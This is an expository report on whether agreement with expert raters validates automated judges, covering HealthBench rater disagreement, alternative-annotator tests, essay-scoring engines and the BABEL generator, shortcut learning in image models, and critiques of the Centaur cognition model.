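HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well language models handle health questions, provides much evidence on why experts disagree. Physicians read a model's reply to a health question and marked whether it met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, even though most cases had only two or three raters.

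The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random in that proportion would agree on about 65% of cases. They actually agreed on about 78%, which by this rough calculation gives a chance-corrected agreement of a little under 0.4.

Little of the disagreement came from a few unusually strict or lenient physicians. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the marks, and removing the seven most extreme physicians' votes lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as specific to the case and largely as a built-in limit on agreement. That overstates the limit, because some of this variation must come from real differences in quality between the replies, which all the physicians could see.

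Their most useful finding is that disagreement depended on the kind of uncertainty, which physicians had labelled in a separate exercise. Where a question lacked context or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high as where there was no uncertainty. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, the odds were no higher. Physicians can apparently agree on whether a reply handles an open medical question well, but they agree less often when the question leaves out facts they need. A tester can therefore reduce disagreement by writing fuller cases, but only somewhat, since missing information explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

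### The alternative annotator test

A system's agreement with a panel does not by itself show whether the system could replace a panel member. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of this for researchers who want a language model to label data or grade answers in place of people. The test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 cases.

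The tester sets one rater aside and checks, for each case, whether the model's answer or that rater's is closer to the other raters' answers. A tie counts for both. Suppose the model does at least as well as Dr A on 80 of 100 cases, and Dr A does at least as well as the model on 85. The model's shortfall is then 0.05. The test allows a shortfall, ε, because the model is cheaper than a person. The model wins against Dr A if a statistical test shows that the true shortfall is smaller than ε. The tester repeats this for every rater, correcting for multiple comparisons, and the model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

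Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd-workers, people recruited online for small paid tasks. In the example, the model passes if it does equally well against the other doctors, even though it represents the panel slightly worse than each of them does. The allowance is largest for experts because their time is the most expensive and reliable raters are harder to match. That may suit a researcher with a limited budget, but a hospital would have reason to allow less when replacing a doctor than when replacing a crowd-worker.

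Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some version of the instructions. Even within a single task, judging photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on colour but struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical.

A small model from the French company Mistral passed the test for consistency in a way that resembles the program that always says "negative". Experts had rated the consistency of machine-written summaries from 1 to 5, and 89% of their ratings were 5s. The model passed because it was the only one that gave 5s nearly as often as they did. Across all the qualities the experts rated, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with theirs.

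Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for tasks where the answer is a category, a model gets the best possible score by always giving the majority's answer. The test therefore cannot reward a model for being right when most of the panel is wrong.

### A version for changing panels

In large projects, different people often rate different cases, so the tester can't set one rater aside. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, including Calderon, 2026) solves this by swapping single answers. For each case, the tester draws three human answers and replaces one with the model's. The tester then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed panels with alpha for the all-human panels, and repeats the comparison on hundreds of random resamples of the data.

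The model passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus the human alpha). This limit is 0.04 when the human alpha is 0.60 and 0.01 when it is 0.90.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. With one standard version of the instructions, the models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and data set, or 35%. With the best of up to five versions for each pairing, they passed in 95, or 47%, though several attempts also give a model more chances to pass by luck.

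Whether models passed depended heavily on the task. All 11 models tested on the opinions in restaurant reviews passed, but none passed on a set about loneliness, where even the best model, given the standard instructions, lowered alpha from the human value of 0.90 to 0.61.

One set contained everyday images with known contents, so Omar and colleagues could check whether passing the test went with accuracy. The human raters were right 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence for the test on a simple task where people are usually right. It is weaker evidence for the test on tasks where experts share mistakes, which Omar and colleagues acknowledge the test cannot detect.

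The allowance also grows as the humans disagree more. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Five of the 19 data sets in their main results fall below that threshold, and most of the five record people's preferences among machine-generated images, video or speech. When alpha is this low, calling a model "as good as a human rater" may tell us almost nothing about how well it judges.

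### Language models as graders

Developers now often use one language model to grade another because having people read every answer is too slow and expensive. HealthBench, for example, uses GPT-4.1 as its grader, which agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas's figures show that this is a modest standard.

Other projects check their graders with different statistics, which makes the results hard to compare. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to judge whether chatbots support or harm people's wellbeing. The majority of expert raters agreed with the model in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, with a kappa of 0.667. The program that found 8 of the 10 sick patients had nearly the same kappa, even though its raw agreement was 93%, because chance agreement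 was about 80% for that program and about 50% here.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI builds graders for news answers. Experts explain their reasoning in interviews, the company turns it into written standards, and other experts apply these to sample answers. The experts' alpha was 0.72 on whether an answer was neutral. The automated grader scored 0.86 against their consensus on F1, which combines the share of the experts' positive verdicts that a grader finds with the share of its own positive verdicts that are correct. Alpha and F1 are on different scales, so these scores do not show that the grader was more reliable than the experts. The company refines a grader until it is about as reliable as the experts or stops improving, so matching the experts is a goal but not a strict requirement.

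Raters can agree on a score but disagree about the reasons for it. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), people and a Claude model scored chatbots' behaviour in 50 difficult scenarios. The human raters had an alpha of 0.73, and their average scores correlated at 0.84 with the model's. But when both identified which listed faults a chatbot had shown, the model's F1 against the human majority was only 0.11. Some of the listed faults may have been ambiguous, but a developer who used this grader to decide what to fix could easily fix the wrong thing.

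### When several answers are acceptable

Defenders of the expert-match criterion can argue that disagreement among experts is not a defect in the standard. If good doctors would treat a patient in different ways, a program that recommends any of those treatments has done well, and only a treatment none of them would choose should count as an error.

Accepting both answers is sometimes right, but a split vote does not prove that both are acceptable. Many of the eye specialists' splits disappeared once someone pointed out a lesion or a speck of dust. Similarly, in HealthBench, physicians disagreed more when they lacked information, but not when the medicine was unsettled. In such cases it is better to let the experts look again, or to give them the missing facts, than to accept both answers.

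A rule that accepts any answer given by at least one expert also becomes easier to satisfy as the panel grows. If each expert has a 5% chance of giving a particular bad answer, the chance that at least one of them gives it is about 14% on a panel of three and 64% on a panel of 20.

The tester can instead ask each expert to mark every answer they would accept. MYCIN's panel did something similar, and its members still disagreed about which prescriptions were acceptable. When experts disagree in this way, the standard is clear only for answers that nearly all of them accept or reject. A program's score on the other answers depends on how the tester combines the experts' judgements.

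### Who chooses the panel

Whoever picks the experts can also influence the result. Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could make a model look good by comparing it with weak raters, and they ask researchers to publish the raters' qualifications and level of agreement. Publishing these details would expose careless raters, but not a panel whose members agree because they share a school of thought.

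Forum AI tries to prevent this by recruiting experts with different professional and political perspectives. If they still disagree after careful thought, which the company calls "reasonable pluralism", it asks a larger group and takes a majority vote if necessary. The final label then depends on which experts the company selects for the larger group. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI developers cannot credibly evaluate their own products. An outside company is more independent, but it too needs to explain its choice of experts. ImpactBench invites outside researchers and other experts to propose criteria, which involves more people in the choice but leaves open what to do when their proposals conflict.

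The make-up of a panel can decide whether a model passes as fit to replace a human rater. Omar and colleagues simulated a pool of raters in which a larger and a smaller group held different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, while a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. They found a similar effect in real ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe. Four models passed against the whole pool, but when they ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one model passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx raters. A developer who reported only the pooled result would hide these failures.

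## Essay scoring and machines built to match trained raters

Testing organisations have used computers to score essays for decades. Their programs learn from essays that trained raters have already scored, and a program succeeds if it gives new essays the scores that raters would give. Unlike photographs of eyes or moles, essays can be written to suit the program. If students learn what earns a high score and write accordingly, the program's scores may stop matching the raters' scores, even if they matched at first.

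### Proxies for good writing

Automated essay scoring began in the 1960s with the American researcher Ellis Page. He called the qualities that raters care about "trins" (from "intrinsic") and the measurable features that a program uses to approximate them "proxes". *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) quotes his example of diction. A computer could not tell whether a student had chosen apt words, but it could calculate the proportion missing from a list of common words. Students with better diction probably use more uncommon words, so this proportion might serve as a prox.

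Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at MIT and a prominent critic of automated scoring, compares a proxy to a private library. Someone whose walls are lined with books is probably well read, but anyone can buy books by the foot, so the books are good evidence only if people usually buy them to read.

ETS, the American organisation that runs the GRE (a test for admission to graduate school), scores essays with a program called e-rater. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, list up to twelve features that it measures. They include errors in grammar and punctuation, variety of sentences, sophistication of vocabulary, organisation and development. E-rater combines them by linear regression:

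score = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is the value of one feature and each *b* is a weight. As Goldberg did with psychologists' ratings, ETS chooses the weights that best reproduce the raters' scores on a large collection of essays.

Some of the features are cruder than their names suggest. Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* (2012) explains how an earlier version of e-rater measured organisation and development. Organisation was the number of expected parts, such as an introduction, main points and a conclusion. In practice, a part was usually a paragraph. Development was the average number of words per part. Multiplying the two gives roughly the length of the essay, and two ETS researchers found that a plain word count could replace both.

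E-rater's developers noted that a program that considered only essay length could agree with raters almost as well as raters agreed with one another, and added, "Clearly, such a system is not valid." They wanted features more clearly connected to good writing, but the formula had no term for whether an argument was sound or a claim was true. Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023) cite a study of Criterion, a classroom system based on e-rater, in which content accounted for only 1% to 6% of the variation in scores.

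### The 2012 comparison with trained markers

In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation funded a comparison of nine scoring engines with trained markers. The researchers, Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner, used 22,029 student essays answering eight questions from the tests of six US states. The University of Akron announced that people and software had achieved "virtually identical levels of accuracy".

The usual pass mark for essay-scoring programs is a weighted kappa of 0.70 between program and human rater. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, trace it to a 2012 ETS report, where it was the preferred level of agreement.

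Critics denied that the engines had matched human markers, and Perelman (2017) collected their objections in *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, a report on plans to automate marking in Australia's national school tests. Five of the eight sets consisted of paragraphs rather than essays, with average lengths of 99 to 173 words. The engines did best on four sets that markers had scored for content rather than writing quality. On those four, the comparison also measured each human marker against the other, but measured the engines against the higher of the two markers' scores. An engine can learn to predict the higher score, whereas a marker simply gives their own. Shermis disputed how much this mattered.

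The organisers had also agreed with the vendors not to test statistically the difference between engines and markers. Bennett and Zhang (2016) later analysed the results in detail in *Validity and Automated Scoring* and, by Perelman's account, found that the human markers were more reliable. Both worked for ETS, which makes e-rater, so they had no obvious motive to understate what machines could do.

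An Australian government agency had nevertheless claimed that every engine agreed with the markers better than the markers agreed with each other. To refute this, Perelman compared the markers with the worst performer, Lexile, which measures how complex a text is, regardless of the question. The table shows four of the sets.

| Essay set | Same score from both markers | Same score from Lexile and markers | Weighted kappa, two markers | Weighted kappa, Lexile and markers |
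|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 31% | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 59% | 47% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 28% | 7% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 29% | 8% | 0.61 | 0.63 |

These figures disprove the agency's claim, but they are not evidence about the better engines. They also show the limits of the 0.70 rule, which the human markers themselves would have failed on set 8. Lexile had a slightly higher kappa than the markers on that set, although it gave the exact score much less often. On set 1, a program that ignored the question came within 0.07 of the markers' kappa.

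In a later version of the study, Shermis accepted that agreement with human scores was not enough. He wrote that a model might match them "for reasons unrelated (or unsatisfactorily related) to the construct of interest". A construct is the ability a test is meant to measure, in this case the ability to write well.

### The BABEL generator

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates from MIT and Harvard wrote a program, the BABEL generator, to produce essays with the features that scoring engines measure but without the writing quality those features are meant to indicate. The program takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical-looking nonsense full of long, rare words, such as "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." The group built it in four weeks, meeting once a week, and its essays received high scores from all four scoring engines the group could access.

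They tested e-rater by paying to use ETS's practice website for the GRE. Because length was one of e-rater's main proxies for quality, Perelman made longer essays by generating two from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together. All 38 essays he submitted scored at least 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, and 16 scored 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long.

The BABEL experiment showed that e-rater could give a high score to a meaningless essay. Its agreement with human raters on ordinary essays had not revealed this, because students who use sophisticated words in long, error-free essays usually also make sense. A BABEL essay would not have earned a 6 in the real GRE, because at least one person also reads each essay. If that reader and e-rater disagree, a second person scores the essay and the final score comes from the two human scores.

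Students can learn some of the methods of a BABEL essay, though none could produce one in an exam. ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China, on average, more than half a point higher than human raters did. They suggested that coaching schools might be responsible because they had students memorise long passages. A human rater may notice that such a passage is slightly off topic, while e-rater rewards its grammar and structure. Perelman suggests that the gap could also arise because Chinese has no equivalent of "a" and "the", and e-rater misses many errors in their use. The gap therefore doesn't prove coaching, but under either explanation e-rater's agreement with human raters varied with who was writing.

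ETS had also tested some tricks itself. In a 2001 study that Cahill and colleagues describe, researchers invited experts to write essays that would fool e-rater. The experts found it easier to get scores that were too high than too low, and they could inflate a score just by repeating paragraphs. In a more reassuring 2014 study, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and between 80% and 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman objects that this is a weak test, since 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words.

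### ETS's detector and Perelman's reply

Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, responded by building a detector for BABEL essays. They generated more than 100,000 of these essays for 100 real exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A 2016 version with a new measure of coherence gave lower scores on three of the five writing tasks, but Cahill and colleagues accepted that the scores were still much too high.

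The detector is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on each case. It was trained on e-rater's measurements of BABEL essays and of genuine essays with similar e-rater scores. It correctly classified all 41,260 essays in a test set that was not part of its training data, about half of which were genuine.

The measurements that inflated e-rater's scores could also expose the fakes, because e-rater and the detector use them differently. In e-rater's regression, rarer vocabulary keeps raising the score, however extreme it becomes. The detector can instead learn which values are normal for students. BABEL's vocabulary was so unusual that its values for one measure did not overlap with the students'.

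Cahill and colleagues then tested whether the detector would penalise honest writers by running it on 434,656 essays from real tests. They report 76 flagged essays in their abstract, but their breakdown by task adds up to 90, of which 76 came from a single task. Either way, the detector flagged only about one essay in 5,000. Human raters had given all but one of the flagged essays the lowest score or judged them impossible to score. ETS also planned to send flagged essays to a person, so the detector would do honest students little harm.

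Perelman replied that the detector solved "a problem that does not exist", since nobody can bring the BABEL generator into an exam. The detector would probably miss a coached student who padded an essay and inserted memorised long words. It also left e-rater's way of scoring unchanged. He argued that if the new version still gave mostly 5s to nonsense on some tasks, it was not measuring writing, even if the nonsense was labelled afterwards.

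Cahill and colleagues conceded part of this, describing BABEL as an extreme case and expecting an essay with a little nonsense mixed into reasonable text to be harder to catch. They also tried a more general measure, the average relatedness in meaning of all pairs of content words in an essay. On four of the tasks, this separated BABEL essays from nearly all genuine ones, but on the fifth, a summary of two sources, the two groups overlapped considerably. This measure is closer to what a reader cares about, but a student could still score well with a bad argument that stayed on one subject.

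Perelman's conclusion that automated scoring "does not work" goes further than his evidence. A program can rank honest essays usefully even if a determined cheat can fool it, especially when a person also reads each essay. But he is right that the detector does not restore the evidence that agreement with raters was supposed to provide. E-rater's agreement was measured on essays by students who were mostly writing for human readers. If teachers train students to satisfy the program, the old figures no longer apply to the essays it has to score.

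### Language models as markers

Language models can score an essay without a fixed list of features. A teacher can give the model the marking criteria and the essay and ask for a score. Li and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of this approach that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. Weighted kappas ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many were below 0.70. Within one study, kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the instructions and the set of essays.

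Li and colleagues did not calculate an average, because some studies reported only their best result and others reported all their results. Most studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now old models. Agreement tended to be higher on well-known public collections of essays than on ordinary classroom work. Li and colleagues point out that low agreement could also be the raters' fault.

Newer models have not removed the variation. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model, prompt and institution*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They tried 27 versions of the prompt for each model on a fifth of the assignments, kept the most accurate version, and tested it on the rest. The highest weighted kappa from any model or combination of models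 was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan.

The models all gave nearly everything a middling mark. When human markers put two assignments ten marks apart, the models put them only about three marks apart. On average, the models' combined marks were 11.6 too high for work that people had marked below 50 out of 100, and 11.9 too low for first-class work (70 or above). Telling the models to avoid this tendency did not make any of them more accurate.

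Using several models as a panel did little to help. All three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors had been independent. At Manchester Metropolitan, the models agreed with one another most and with the human markers least. A university that checked one model's marks against another's could easily mistake a shared error for evidence that the marks were right.

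Corsi and colleagues also measured 33 features of each text, such as word count, variety of vocabulary and sentence complexity. The human marks were reliably related to five of them and the models' combined marks to 20. A summary of the features, together with the university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the combined marks but only 11.1% of the variation in the human ones. Some of this gap arises because marks that vary from one marker to another are harder to predict. But the models also gave credit for complex sentences. The markers showed no sign of doing so, though the estimate for them is uncertain enough that they may have given some credit too.

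Each assignment had only one official human mark, so the study could not measure how well the markers agreed. Studies of British psychology departments have found correlations between markers ranging from 0.47 to 0.93. The strongest model's correlation with the Cambridge markers was 0.67, which falls within that range, but the results at Manchester Metropolitan do not.

### Counting words

*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) compared language models with the crudest proxy. Eighteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored 1,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. Human raters had already scored the essays from 1 to 6. No model reached a weighted kappa of 0.70. The best, GLM-5.2, reached 0.604, compared with 0.745 between human raters in the full collection. Here too the models avoided extreme scores. On average, they gave 4.00 to essays that raters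 had scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that raters had scored 1.

Next, Rangel and Davalos used 100 of the human scores to calibrate various methods. For the method that used only length, they found how many words an essay typically needed to earn each score. They then tested the methods on the other 900 essays and averaged the results over 40 random choices of the 100.

| Method | Weighted kappa with human scores |
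|---|---|
| Best single model, calibrated | 0.538 |
| Best single model, not calibrated | 0.575 |
| Average of the three best models, calibrated | 0.621 |
| Essay length alone, calibrated | 0.688 |
| Two human raters, full collection | 0.745 |
| Three best models plus essay length, calibrated | 0.758 |

(The uncalibrated figure is below 0.604 because the best model in each round was the one that did best on only 100 essays.)

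Essay length alone beat every open-weight model. Calibration gave it some advantage, because a word count can take hundreds of values and so allows finer boundaries than a model's whole-number scores. But length also beat the calibrated average of three models, which allows finer boundaries than a single model's scores.

The abstract's claim that length beat every language model is too broad. Rangel and Davalos also tested four of Anthropic's commercial models, but only on 50 essays. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, both above the figure for length. With so few essays, Fable's true level could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85, so the study does not settle whether counting words can match the strongest models.

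Human scores had a correlation of 0.73 with essay length, while the typical model's scores had a correlation of only 0.42. The average human score rose from 1.88 in the shortest fifth of the essays to 4.07 in the longest fifth. The models lost agreement partly because their scores depended less on length than the raters' scores did. Critics had faulted e-rater for relying too heavily on length, but a program that relied on it too little would also have matched these raters less well.

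It is harder to say whether the raters were wrong to favour long essays. Cahill and colleagues note that a student who writes well under time pressure usually writes more. A longer essay also has room for more evidence and explanation. Raters may have rewarded good writing, evidence and explanation rather than length itself, or they may have read quickly and taken a full page as a sign of quality. Rangel and Davalos could not separate these possibilities, because their only measure of quality was the raters' scores. An experiment could do so by giving raters the same essay with and without padding.

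In data Perelman collected, essay length predicted 40% to 60% of the variation in scores when students had 25 minutes to write, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. In untimed psychology essays with a word limit, it predicted only 1.7%. Longer essays are therefore not better in general, and length is strongly connected with scores mainly in short tests on unfamiliar subjects, which are also the tests that organisations most want to automate.

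This weakens the human ceiling as a standard for essay scoring. Two raters who only counted words would agree perfectly, so a kappa of 0.745 between raters does not show that they were judging the quality of the writing. Still, both the raters and the models must have been responding to something in the text besides its length, because the models' scores matched the raters' to some extent even among essays of similar length, and adding the models to the word count raised kappa from 0.688 to 0.758.

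By the expert-match criterion, the combination of three models and length is the best method in the table, and it slightly exceeds the agreement between human raters. It would also be easy to exploit. In one calibration that Rangel and Davalos give as an example, the formula was

*s* = −6.91 + 0.57*m* + 1.39 ln(words)

where *m* is the average of the three models' scores. An essay's final score depends on how many of five cut-points *s* exceeds. Suppose all three models give an essay a 3. At 300 words, *s* is about 2.7 and the final score is 3. At 610 words, *s* is about 3.7 and the final score is 4. Doubling the length always adds 0.96 to *s*, as much as if all three models had raised their scores by 1.7 points. A student who learned this would do better to add words than to improve the argument.

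Length is also unreliable when the question changes. Rangel and Davalos tested the combined method on each of seven questions after fitting it to essays on the other six. It averaged 0.74 but fell to 0.63 on a question about car-free cities, which had the longest essays. The best uncalibrated model reached 0.70 on that question. They advise against using length to decide scores that matter to students. They recommend that researchers report how well a word count agrees with the raters on the same essays, so readers can see how much of a program's agreement goes beyond it.

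Researchers call a feature like this a shortcut when it predicts the expert's answer without being a good reason for it. Programs that interpret medical images use shortcuts too, but in essay scoring, students can supply them deliberately. Neither Corsi and colleagues nor Rangel and Davalos tested students who knew how the models marked essays. A language model may well recognise BABEL's nonsense, but students could still learn to write the complex sentences that, according to Corsi and colleagues, the models reward, or have another language model write them. To find out whether the model would still agree with human raters, researchers would need to let students practise against it, then ask raters who had not seen its scores to mark the essays.

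## Matching answers reached in a different way

The BABEL generator was built to make e-rater's scores disagree with those of human raters. Agreement can also break down unintentionally when a hospital or researcher uses a system on cases unlike those it was tested on. Critics often take such a failure as evidence that the system never reached its answers the way people do.

Two systems that use the same information in the same way should respond alike to any change in the input. So if a change leads a program and trained people to different answers, their processes differ somewhere. The comparison with people is necessary because a radiologist may also do worse with images from an unfamiliar machine, so a program's poor results on those images don't by themselves show that it works differently.

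### Clever Hans and the photographer's label

In 1904 a Berlin horse called Hans became famous for answering questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him for years, and Hans could apparently add, read numbers and tell the time. A commission of experts watched him and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans was usually right when he could see a questioner who knew the answer, and usually wrong otherwise. Pfungst noticed that questioners leaned forward slightly as the tapping began, and that Hans stopped when they straightened a little, without meaning to, at the right number.

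Hans was using the questioner's posture as a shortcut. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported a similar shortcut in an image classifier. They used a method that highlights the parts of a picture that contributed most to the classifier's answer. For photographs of horses, it often highlighted a source label in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers removed the label, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The ordinary test had not exposed the problem because its photographs came from the same collection as the training pictures and carried the same source labels.

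### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups reported programs that detected the disease in chest X-rays with near-perfect accuracy. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined such programs in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). They trained models on the kind of data these groups had used. The X-rays of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources, so a model could do well by recognising where an image came from.

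The models' area under the curve was about 0.99 on new images from the same sources, but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from other hospitals. Guessing would give 0.5. DeGrave and colleagues found that the models relied on the lungs but also on the markers that technicians place beside the patient, the position of the shoulders and the edges of the image. Taking both groups of images from the same region of Spain did not solve the problem.

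### Equal scores, different behaviour

A careful researcher can avoid a badly assembled collection of X-rays, but *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, describes a problem that remains with better data. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. There are several ways to score well given the same data, and which one a model learns depends on chance.

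D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs with the same settings, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies classified about 76% of ordinary test photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to about 20%, and the standard deviation rose to more than two points. Accuracy on the ordinary test did not predict which copies would do better on the pixelated photographs. D'Amour and colleagues saw the same pattern in models that grade diabetic eye disease. Those models differed more from one another on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

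Even two programs with the same design, training data and score may have learned to use different features. An agreement score is therefore weaker evidence of how a program reaches its answers than the X-ray study alone would suggest.

### Medical language models in 2025

Tests of language models have found related weaknesses. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Suhana Bedi and colleagues took 68 multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", making that the right choice. A model that works out the answer should choose the new option when that answer is missing from the list. All six models did worse on the altered questions. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in steps before answering, and by about 38 points for Llama 3.3. The study did not give doctors the altered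 questions, and some of the fall may reflect the difficulty of rejecting every other option, which people also find hard.

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Yu Gu and colleagues gave models diagnostic questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* without the accompanying pictures. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered about 81% correctly with the pictures and about 68% without them. A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can interpret medical images. The model wasn't necessarily cheating, because a patient's age and symptoms are good reasons to favour one diagnosis over another.

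Developers have since replaced all these models, so the figures may not hold for current ones. But the method still applies, and researchers have used it most thoroughly on a model of human psychology.

### Centaur

Centaur was built to predict the choices of ordinary participants in psychology experiments, including their mistakes, whereas most systems in this report are meant to match experts' answers. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, covering more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained the model to predict each choice from the instructions and everything earlier in that participant's session. Many of the experiments are bandit tasks, in which a person repeatedly picks one of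 several options, sees the reward and tries to learn which option is best.

The score is the average negative log-likelihood. For each choice, the negative log-likelihood is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person picked. A perfect prediction scores 0, and giving two options equal probability scores 0.69. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with the original Llama and with specialised cognitive models, which are formulas psychologists designed to describe how people learn or decide in a particular kind of task.

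| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the training experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A bandit task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

For new participants, these scores mean that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat these models in all but one experiment.

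Two details make Centaur's lead less impressive. In the main comparison, each specialised model used the same parameter values for every participant, whereas Centaur could learn each participant's habits from earlier in the session. In the three-option task, the specialised model used parameter values from a two-option task and did only slightly better than guessing, which would score 1.10.

Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play some tasks alone, using its own choices as the history. In one bandit task, it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to the 52.8 that people earned. Namazova, Musslick and colleagues (2025) tested this further in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* and found that Centaur's behaviour differed systematically from people's. Predicting a person's next choice is easier than playing alone, because the transcript replaces each wrong prediction with the person's actual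 choice.

Binz and colleagues called Centaur a foundation model of human cognition and said the next step was to translate it into a unified theory of cognition. Their critics doubt that Centaur has captured anything about the thinking behind people's choices, even though it predicts those choices well.

### Removing the instructions

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) traced much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in people's sequences of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. When they removed the task and left only the past choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when the past choices were removed.

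Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. They deleted the instructions in one condition and everything except the participant's choices in another. In a third, they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised models on all four tasks without instructions or with the misleading order, and on two tasks when given only past choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

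They also found that every change made Centaur's predictions worse, so it was using some of the removed text. The misleading instruction is a doubtful test of understanding, because Centaur was trained to predict what a participant would do next. The altered text told the participant to press J, then showed a participant who often pressed something else. A person asked to predict the next key would also rely on those earlier presses rather than the instruction. Deleting the instructions also leaves clues. In one task, each round still described a tree and reported how many points the participant would have gained by planting it.

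### A wider retest

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated the exercise on many more experiments. They trained smaller models on Centaur's data and removed parts of the text step by step. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

retention = (guessing score − score with parts removed) / (guessing score − score with full text)

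A value of 1 means nothing was lost, 0 means the model did no better than guessing, and a negative value means it did worse. The table shows averages for eight models on 27 experiments.

| Text given to the model | Retention |
|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| The list of possible answers, the past choices, and placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
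| The list of possible answers and the past choices only | −0.26 |

As in Liu and Ding's tests, removing the instructions reduced performance only slightly, while hiding what participants saw and how many points they won eliminated almost all of it. Xie and Zhu's finding about past choices held for the two tasks of this kind that they studied, but not on average across the 27.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly affected predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, because the order carries no information. It did affect predictions in a task where people choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, because each offer depends on the previous answer. These results count against the simplest version of the claim that the models rely on shortcuts, although the models tested were not Centaur itself.

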